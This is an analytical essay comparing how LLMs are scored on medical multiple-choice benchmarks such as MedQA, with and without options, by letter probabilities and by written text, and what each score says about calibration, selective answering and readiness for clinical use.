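MedQA with options barely distinguishes the best models any more. The top four score within a point of each other and well above the 87.0% that Nananukul and Kejriwal give for human experts. All 12 models answered the same 52% of the questions correctly, and only 12 questions were missed by every model. Without options, GPT-5.6 Luna leads Qwen 3.7 Plus by 6.3 points, although the two tied with options.

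The two MedGemma models had the largest falls, which Nananukul and Kejriwal take as a sign that medically trained models rely more on the options. MedGemma 4B's results give reasons to doubt this. Its fall on MedBullets, 28.4 points, was only average. Its MedQA score with options, 85.5%, came from the third-party service. Its fall on MedQA would be 21 points instead of 42 if measured from the 64.4% that its developers report. The discrepancy is smaller for the 27B model, which scored 92.0% against the 87.7% cited in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*.

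Part of the fall may also come from less reasoning. MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question without options, including the question itself, so it can have written hardly any reasoning. Token use dropped by about 90% in the three models with the largest falls, and by no more than 78% in the others. Some of this drop is natural because there are no options to go through, but Qwen 3.5 9B had its reasoning mode on when it saw the options and, judging from its token count, probably off when it didn't.

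### Unsuitable questions and strict marking

Some questions can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, but many statements about that tooth are true. Another asks which of the following is a gene-editing tool. The expected answer is CRISPR, but TALENs, an older tool, would be just as correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't describe removing such questions.

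In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question to work without answer options and drop those it couldn't convert. MedQA lost 14 of its 1,273 questions, while MedMCQA shrank from 4,183 to about 3,000, of which they used 1,000. To mark the answers, they used one judge model to match each written answer to the original options and a second to decide whether answers that matched none of them were still correct.

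Three models appear in both papers, and their scores without options are very different:

| Model | Benchmark | Nananukul and Kejriwal, with → without | Cocchieri and colleagues, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | MedQA | 90.6% → 68.2% | 91.8% → 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MedMCQA | 75.5% → 42.4% | 76.6% → 69.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | MedQA | 85.3% → 62.0% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | MedMCQA | 68.8% → 34.5% | 70.8% → 65.2% |
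| MedGemma 4B | MedQA | 85.5% → 43.1% | 65.7% → 73.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | MedMCQA | 73.0% → 32.6% | 57.8% → 56.2% |

For the two GPT-OSS models, the papers agree to within 2 points with options and differ by 21 to 31 points without them.

Dropping the unsuitable questions explains almost none of the gap on MedQA. Even if GPT-OSS 120B had got all 14 dropped questions wrong, leaving them out would raise its score only from 68.2% to 69.0%. Dropping them could matter much more on MedMCQA. If the model had got every unsuitable question wrong, and these made up the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's sample, its score would rise from 42.4% to about 59%, still 11 points short of the other paper's figure.

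GPT-4.1 may also have kept too many questions. MedQA questions often ask for the best next step in treating a patient, and several steps can be reasonable. Such a question makes sense without its options but doesn't have a single right answer.

The marking standard probably explains more. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge decided whether an answer matched the key, whereas Cocchieri and colleagues' first judge decided which option it fitted. The second method restores some of the help the model lost when the options were removed. For example, one model answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. A judge comparing that answer with the key could reject it as too vague, but a judge choosing among four options would probably accept it if no other option involved DNA damage.

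Both teams checked their judges, and neither check found enough errors to explain a 21-point difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a licensed veterinarian review 50 verdicts, including 25 rejections, and the reviewer agreed with every rejection. With a sample of 25, about 11% of the judge's rejections could still be wrong, which would lower measured accuracy by 5 or 6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal also wrote a more lenient marking guide but don't report the scores it gives. Cocchieri and colleagues found that people agreed with 95.5% of 300 matches between answers and options.

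Most of the answers that Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge rejected were probably not among the original options. Their models repeated the correct option word for word 3,892 times, about 25% of the accepted answers, but repeated a wrong option only 482 times, about 3% of the rejected ones. If models are equally likely to use the exact wording in both cases, only about one rejected answer in eight was a listed wrong option. The rest would be near misses or unlisted answers. A model shown the options can rule out such an answer and choose again.

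Cocchieri and colleagues may have marked answers too generously. All six of their small models scored 7 to 15 points higher on MedQA without the options. They conclude that wrong options interfere with small models' reasoning. That is possible, but their first judge, Qwen3-32B, is much larger than these models and sees both the question and the options, so it may sometimes count a vague answer as correct. For GPT-OSS 120B, the true drop in MedQA score without the options is probably between the 2 points in one paper and the 22 in the other.

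How answers are marked affects whether removing the options widens or narrows the gap between large and small models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the larger model from each developer leads the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. In Cocchieri and colleagues' results, the gap on MedQA narrows when the options are removed.

*It is Too Many Options* (2025), an earlier benchmark of paired questions, also found that scores fell when models had to answer without the options. The average loss was 39.43 points across GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models.

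### "None of the other answers"

Another way to test dependence on the options is to keep the list but remove the correct answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions using chain of thought:

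| Model | Original | Modified | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The sample is small, and the published confidence intervals seem to come from a different version of the sample, since their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68.

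Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same, but the task is different. The original version only requires a model to find the best option, while the modified one requires it to reject the other three, so it has to be sure enough that they are all wrong.

Cocchieri and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,259 MedQA questions but didn't have a clinician check each one. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, very close to Bedi and colleagues' result. Accuracy for GPT-5-mini, a newer model, fell from 94.4% to 72.4%.

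MedGemma 4B scored only 4.7% on this test, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet without options it got 73.0% right under Cocchieri and colleagues' marking, and 43.1% under Nananukul and Kejriwal's. If it had worked out its own answer and then looked for it in the list, it should have chosen "none" far more often. Its low score mainly reflects that it almost never chooses "none", which is a serious weakness but not the same as lacking the knowledge.

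Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models on four medical benchmarks, including part of MedQA; the journal version from December 2025 covers five. For the five large models, they sampled 100 questions that all five had answered correctly. They then changed those questions in three ways and measured how often each model stayed correct:

- They shuffled the options, or mixed them with extra ones to make a list of 26.
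- They turned the question into a true-or-false question about one answer, with or without showing the other options.
- They removed the correct option and either added "None of the above" to the list or told the model to reply that way if no option was right.

Large models mostly handled shuffling, but small models, which were tested on a separate sample of questions, did much worse. Every model had trouble when the correct option was missing. When "None of the above" appeared only as an instruction, most models were right less than 40% of the time on questions they had all answered correctly before.

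Choosing questions that every model had answered correctly favors easy ones, so the results on a full benchmark could be worse. The baseline scores also probably contain a copying mistake, because o1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model have identical counts of correct answers on three of the four benchmarks.

### Answering with the question hidden

Cocchieri and colleagues also ran the reverse test, hiding the question and showing three models only the four options. They told each model in the prompt that it had been trained on the benchmark and should recall the answer, or guess if it could not.

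| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medical subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8% | 39.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.0% | 36.6% | 48.4% |

Guessing would give 25%. The paper's headline claim that some models score above 50% with the question hidden holds only for the MMLU averages, not for MedQA or MedMCQA.

Some of these correct answers required medical knowledge. In one MedQA question, the options were a foot brace, two kinds of foot surgery and reassurance. GPT-5-mini inferred that the patient was probably a baby with an inward-turning foot, and correctly chose reassurance on the grounds that the flexible form usually corrects itself. Other correct answers were luck. For a question about how quickly alginate, a dental molding material, sets, the options were four lengths of time, and GPT-5-mini picked "3-4 mins" based on roughly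 how long a muscle relaxant lasts.

The effect on a normal MedQA score is much smaller than 44.1% might suggest. Let $k$ be the share of questions a model can answer unaided, and $h$ its accuracy from the options alone. If it falls back on the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, and they are equally helpful on every question, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1 - k)\,h$$

GPT-5-mini scored 94.4% on MedQA with the question and options. With $h$ = 0.441, this gives $k$ = 90.0%, compared with 92.5% if it guessed blindly on the questions it couldn't answer. The clues in the options change the estimated share of questions it can answer without them by only 2.5 points. Cocchieri and colleagues measured 90.1% without options, though the match is this close partly by luck. On MedMCQA, the same formula predicts 70.1%, and they measured 75.8%.

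### Memorized questions

A model could also do well because it saw the questions during training. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, models with higher exam scores generally reconstructed more questions from the options alone.

Their follow-up checks suggest that the models were mostly inferring the questions instead of remembering them. They had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 120 successful reconstructions. It judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The lack of distinctive details is weak evidence by itself because the prompt had asked the models not to invent patient details.

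In a second, more convincing check, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each of the 12 models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked it to write the rest. If the models had memorized the text, telling them which benchmark it came from should have helped. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the real text, they averaged 22.4 when the prompt named the benchmark and 22.3 when it didn't. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word with the name, and 4 without it. A model could still have learned an answer from a web page discussing the question without memorizing the question's wording.

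With the options shown, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. Without the options, the gap grew to 14.5 points. The larger gap could mean that the models had memorized those questions, but a question whose options clearly point to one topic may also have an answer that is easy to think of. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. So the link between reconstruction and accuracy seems to come mostly from some questions being easier than others.

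Wen and colleagues disagree about small models, taking the drop after shuffling as a sign that these models had memorized answers. Position bias would also make a model change its answer when the options move, so shuffling can't distinguish it from memorization.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, and generated textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. Because no model could have learned about the organ beforehand, a high score on the questions would have to come from clues in the text or from test-taking skill.

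### What this means for the two scores

Letter scoring and text scoring normally both show the model the options, so neither measures what it can recall unaided.

MedGemma 4B is an example of how poorly the usual scores measure recall. On MedMCQA, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 51.8% with letter scoring and 47.6% with text scoring. Using different samples of the questions without options, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 32.6%, well below both scores, and Cocchieri and colleagues measured 56.2%, above both. To measure recall, an evaluator has to test the model without the options and specify exactly how close a written answer must be to count as correct.

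## What each score says about readiness for clinical use

A benchmark score measures a model together with a prompt and a way of reading the answer. If a hospital changes any of these, the score may no longer apply. Whether the log-probability score or the text score matters more therefore depends on how the hospital wants to use the model.

Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts patients' messages into "emergency", "same day", "routine" and "no appointment needed". The software can compare the model's probabilities for the four categories and pick the highest. Log-probability scoring uses this same method, whereas text scoring grades written replies, which this software doesn't produce. Software that assigns billing codes can work the same way with a longer list.

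Text scoring is more relevant for an assistant that writes to patients or doctors, because they see only the text. If the model ranks the right diagnosis first but writes a different one, the patient gets the wrong diagnosis.

### Tools that pick from a list

Several companies now sell *decision models*, which take a question with a fixed set of options and return a choice and a probability for each option. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 13 of these models and 15 generative set-ups on the MedQA test set in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. The generative models had to give just a letter as their final answer, but most could reason first. The decision models' probabilities aren't necessarily token probabilities, so the results are only a rough guide to how well letter scoring would do.

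| System | Type | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | Generative | 96.9% | $0.86 | 2.5 s |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | Generative | 94.5% | $6.71 | 44.3 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | Generative | 94.2% | $0.075 | 2.5 s |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 89.1% | $0.037 | 0.3 s |
| JEV 1.13 | Decision | 88.3% | $0.026 | 0.3 s |
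| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | Generative | 85.0% | $0.13 | 1.7 s |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, reasoning off | Generative | 78.3% | $0.44 | 0.4 s |
| Kev 4B | Decision | 67.7% | $0.012 | 0.6 s |

Freyer and colleagues compared every decision model with every generative set-up, 195 pairs in total. The generative set-up was significantly more accurate in 168 pairs and the decision model in 14.

Most of the generative models' lead probably comes from reasoning. Kimi K2.5 scored 9.5 points lower with reasoning turned off, which put it below five of the decision models. The other two generative models run without reasoning, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored even lower. First-token letter scoring also leaves out reasoning, so a hospital that chose it for speed could expect a similar loss.

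The lower price of decision models is a weak argument for them. Luna Decisions costs about 4 cents less per 1,000 questions than Luna with low reasoning, but it gets about 51 more of them wrong. Freyer and colleagues don't know whether the two versions share the same underlying model. The saving is worthwhile only if each extra error costs less than a tenth of a cent. Speed is a better argument, because a tool that has to check every action of another AI system may not have 2.5 seconds for each check.

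MedQA is also a poor test of coding or triage. Each question has four options, exactly one of them correct, and enough information to choose it. A coding tool may have to choose among thousands of codes for a patient record that supports several of them, or none. The clinic would have to test the tool on its own list of categories.

### Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

A tool that reads probabilities can also show users how confident the model is and pass doubtful cases to a person. Users can ask a chatbot to state its confidence in words, but this works much less well.

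In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,522 MedQA questions. They told nine models to write "The correct answer is:" and a letter, then a confidence level from 0 to 100. They also recorded the probability of the letter each model wrote. Because the letter followed a fixed phrase, they could measure its probability at the point where the model was about to answer.

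In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns split each model's answers at the token probability that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability | Right above the cutoff | Right below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
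| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

For all nine models, token probability was a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was correct. Stated confidence was nearly useless for the weaker models, which typically gave a figure above 80 whether they were right or wrong. The results in the last two columns are probably slightly too favorable, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same questions they tested it on.

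*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025) found that models' stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. It asked 12 models to state their confidence on 1,965 versions of 655 exam questions. No model's average confidence was more than 6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and Qwen2 7B's average was slightly higher on wrong answers.

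These models are all older, but newer ones give similar results. The AUCs for the 13 decision models ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

A high AUC means only that the ranking of the answers is useful. The probabilities themselves can still be far too high. Confidence is *calibrated* if, among all the answers with a probability of 0.90, about 90% are right. One measure that takes this into account is the *Brier score*,

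$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the model's answer to question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 0.50 would score 0.25. The token probabilities of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.35, which is worse than that, even though their AUC of 0.74 shows that they ranked the answers fairly well. GPT-4o's scored 0.09, but its stated confidence was almost as good on this measure, at 0.10.

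A hospital should check, on separate questions, how often answers with a token probability of 0.97 are right before it shows a doctor "97% confident" next to one.

The software's choice of probability also matters. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "The", 0.02 to B and 0.01 to C. The probability of B is 0.02 when every possible token is counted, but 0.67 when only B and C are. Bentegeac and colleagues used the first kind of probability and the decision models return the second, so the same cutoff wouldn't mean the same thing for both.

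### Answering only above a cutoff

A simple way to use confidence is to accept an answer if its probability is at least $\tau$ and send the rest to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers accepted}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{answers accepted}}$$

JEV, one of the decision models, gives these results with a cutoff of 0.90:

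| JEV's probability for its answer | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Below 0.90 | 396 | 134 | 33.8% |
| All | 1,273 | 149 | 11.7% |

Coverage is 69%, and the error rate falls from 11.7% to 1.7%. A person then has to answer the other 396 questions. If they answer all of them correctly, 15 errors remain out of 1,273.

GPT-6.1 Sol made 40 errors on the full test with no human help. To match it, the reviewer could make only 25 errors on the 396 questions, which means getting about 94% right. That would be difficult, because these are the questions JEV found hard. Human experts score about 87% on MedQA, according to the figure that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite. A reviewer at that level would leave about 51 errors on these questions, for a total of 66 on the full test. On this benchmark, waiting two more seconds for a model that reasons would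 leave fewer errors than having an expert check the faster model's doubtful answers.

The same cutoff can also give very different error rates for different models. Solar Decide, another decision model, gave 1,017 answers a probability of at least 0.90. Their average probability was 0.979, nearly the same as the 0.982 for JEV's confident answers, but 10.8% of them were wrong. A hospital that switched from JEV to Solar Decide and kept its cutoff would accept more than six times as many errors per accepted answer.

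Some models' probabilities also change from run to run. Freyer and colleagues ran each decision model three times. JEV chose the same option in all three runs on 98.1% of questions, but its probability for that option was exactly the same on only 45%. The changes were small, averaging about 0.015 between two runs, but they can still affect which answers get reviewed. If answers below 0.90 went to a reviewer, one that scored 0.91 in one run and 0.89 in the next would be reviewed only the second time. Luna Decisions returned identical answers and probabilities every time.

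### Comparing margins between models

The log-probability margin between the top two options can serve the same purpose. *TCMQA* recorded it for 29 models on questions about traditional Chinese medicine. In every model family, answers with larger margins were more often right.

The team then subtracted each model's average margin on wrong answers from its average margin on right ones. The difference was 9.5 for Qwen2.5 14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5 9B, although the two had similar accuracy (78.0% and 75.0%). For Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 13B it was below 1. The team concludes that a model with a small difference shouldn't be trusted to decide when to answer.

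This conclusion doesn't follow from the differences alone. A margin is also the difference between two logits, so dividing all of a model's logits by a temperature $T$ divides every margin by $T$:

$$m_T = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{T} = \frac{m}{T}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the logits of the top two letters. With $T$ = 3.06, Qwen2.5's difference between them would shrink from 9.5 to 3.1. Its answers and their order from most to least confident would stay the same, so a reviewer who checked the least confident 20% would see the same questions.

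*TCMQA* warns that margins from different models aren't comparable and notes that Qwen3.5's fall in a much narrower range than those of other families. Qwen3.5's smaller difference may therefore partly reflect this narrower range. To find out which model's margins better identify its errors, an evaluator would have to compare the models' AUCs, or their error rates at the same coverage.

### The probability of a longer reply

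The scores discussed so far apply to answers that are a single letter or category. An assistant's written reply can also be scored by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, but whether this works depends on what the total is used for.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied 14 models on six benchmarks, including MedQA. Within a benchmark, replies with a higher total probability were usually right more often. The relationship was near perfect in one example on mathematics and weaker but still positive on MedQA. (They sorted the replies into ten groups before calculating this correlation, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual questions.)

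Among 32 replies to the same question, the more probable ones were not correct more often on average, except in mathematics. The correlation between probability and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for about as many.

Both results make sense if probability mostly reflects how hard the question is. Easy questions get replies that are both probable and correct, but difficulty is the same for every reply to one question, so it can't distinguish the correct replies from the wrong ones. The total could therefore help a clinic decide which patients' questions need a doctor, but not which of two replies to send. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the Qwen3 models' thinking mode was off in the main tests, so larger reasoning models could behave differently.

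A reply's total probability also includes the choice of wording, which has little to do with whether the medicine is right. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in another paper called *Mind the Gap*, had models write a long answer to exam questions and put the chosen letter in brackets. They compared several ways of predicting whether the answer was right. These are the AUCs for two reasoning models on common specialties such as cardiology and pediatrics:

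| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek-R1 70B | s1.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Total log-probability of the reply | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among ten sampled replies | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Testoni and Calixto measured hesitation by the length of the model's reasoning, the number of questions within that reasoning, and how often the word "Wait" appeared. They trained a small regression on these counts, using questions with known answers.

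For both models, agreement among repeated replies was the best indicator of whether an answer was right. If a model writes ten replies and all of them choose B, B is more likely to be right than if five choose B and five choose C. Measuring agreement doesn't require log-probabilities, so it also works with models from companies that don't release them, but it takes ten replies per question instead of one.

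The more accurate model wasn't always the better calibrated one. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama's confidence was better calibrated.

### Assistants that write to people

Text scoring is more relevant to an assistant than log-probability scoring because it uses the text the user will read. But it usually checks only which option that text selects.

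A model can choose the right option and still explain it wrongly. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of GPT-4 Vision, an early image-reading model, on diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal. The model matched experts in choosing the right option, but about 30% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation. Newer models may well do better. A doctor who reads "B, because the scan shows a fracture" may act on the fracture, but an exam score would reflect only whether B was correct.

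Rankings can also change when the tasks are open-ended. Warner and colleagues ranked 61 models on tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations, then tested 12 of them on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks and eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 went from fifth to first. Language models graded the open-ended tasks, and one of the usual judges was GPT-5 mini, from the same company as GPT-5.2. But a Gemini model was the second judge on most of these tasks, so bias toward a company's own models is unlikely to be the only explanation. The two sets of tasks also cover different material, so format alone doesn't explain the change in ranking.

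Physicians marked the answers in the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues. Their marks are stronger evidence of what a medically trained reader would accept, but each answer filled in only one blank. The marks don't show whether a model would notice an emergency, leave out a warning or explain a treatment clearly.

A model can also gain marks on an exam by answering when it should ask for more information. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions that may refer to a missing picture, though they didn't check whether each picture was necessary. Excluding these questions changed no system's accuracy by more than 1.1 points, so the models evidently answered most of them about as accurately as the rest. In a clinic, a sensible assistant would sometimes ask to see the picture. Letter scoring can't record that reply, and text scoring would normally mark it wrong.

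### When members of the public use the model

Neither score accounts for the person who asks the question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults to test how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which somebody at home has to decide whether to seek care, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to four groups, and each participant worked through up to two scenarios. Three of the groups each had to use a particular language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

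Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. In all three model groups, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the best course of action. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

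The models mentioned the right condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants supplied more later in just seven of those. They also left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so participants had to work out which to believe.

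Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores could have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models typically scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark, but their scores on the questions for a scenario had little relation to how well participants did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

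The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each MedQA score rests on about 24 questions (236 across ten scenarios), so its standard error is around 8 points, which is enough noise to hide a moderate relationship. The difference in level is much harder to dismiss, since the models alone named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time.

According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues conclude that current models aren't ready for use in direct patient care. The models they tested date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness instead of having one, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully. Developers can't settle whether a model is ready by having another language model play the patient, because when Bean and colleagues tried that, the simulated patients did better than the human participants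 and only weakly predicted their results.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* cites a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with usual resources, although the model did well by itself.

### Whether to report log-probability scores

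Log-probability scores are still worth reporting for an assistant because they can help developers tell whether a low text score comes from formatting. *TCMQA* records both scores for this reason.

Suppose a model scores 74% with letter scoring and 66% with text scoring, and 12% of its text replies have no readable answer. It got 75% of the readable replies right (0.66 / 0.88), about the same as its letter score. The unreadable replies could then explain the whole difference, and the developer should work on the answer format. If every reply had been readable, the developer would have to look for another cause, such as different prompts or faulty reasoning.

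Log-probability scores are also enough for comparing base models, since nobody is about to put a base model in front of patients.

A high log-probability score is poor evidence that an assistant is safe. When B is correct, this scoring would give the same mark to a model that writes "B" and to one that gives B the highest probability but then recommends the treatment for C.

Format problems are sometimes easy to fix, and the log-probability score then shows how good the assistant will be once they are fixed. The developer can prove this by fixing the format and running the text test again. If the text score rises, that is the score to report, and if it doesn't, the problem wasn't the format.

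Text scores can vary a lot between set-ups, as MedGemma 4B's did, partly because of answer extraction. Patients read the reply directly, so extraction errors don't affect them. Bad extraction can be addressed by improving the extraction program or having people mark a sample of replies. Switching to log-probability scoring only hides the problem, because it ignores the reply.

Yang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for exam scores, as a first screen, since a model that can't reach 60% on MedQA might not be worth testing in a clinical trial. This is reasonable, but 60% is now a very low bar. All 28 systems in the October 2026 comparison cleared it, and the weakest scored 67.7%. The scoring method would matter more with a higher bar. At 90%, Kimi K2.5 would pass with its reasoning on and fail with it off, so screening by first-token letter scores could reject a model that does well in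 the form people would use.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a score on a medical benchmark should give enough detail for a reader to tell which system it describes:

- The exact prompt and chat template for each method, including any solved examples and any phrase placed at the start of the reply. For letter scoring, this includes which token stands for each letter, with or without a space.
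- The model version, the service that ran it, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the limit on reply length and the number of retries.
- The method of answer extraction, how well it agrees with human readers, and how many replies were refusals, cut off or unreadable for other reasons.
- Accuracy under both methods on the same questions, with the number of options.
- The mismatch rate, and how many questions only one method got right.
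- If the tool will use probabilities to decide what to send to a person, the coverage and error rate at a cutoff chosen in advance.

Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten retries when a reply failed or had no valid answer. GLM-5, an open model, scored 89.7% on its first attempts and 95.0% after retries. A hospital whose software doesn't retry should expect the lower score.

When a company doesn't release log-probabilities, an evaluator can't report the letter score or the mismatch rate and should say so. The rest of the list still applies.

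The results themselves take only a few lines. For an invented model on the four-option MedQA test set, they could read:

> The model answered 942 of 1,273 questions correctly (74.0%) under letter scoring and 904 (71.0%) under text scoring, which used greedy decoding and no retries. It was right only under letter scoring on 72 questions and only under text scoring on 34. The two methods gave different answers on 146 questions (11.5%), including 45 where the text reply had no readable answer, which we counted as wrong.

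The 3-point gap is mostly a formatting problem. Text scoring marked 904 of the 1,228 readable replies correct, or 73.6%. If the 45 unreadable replies had been correct at the same rate, they would have added about 33 right answers and cut letter scoring's lead from 38 questions to 5.
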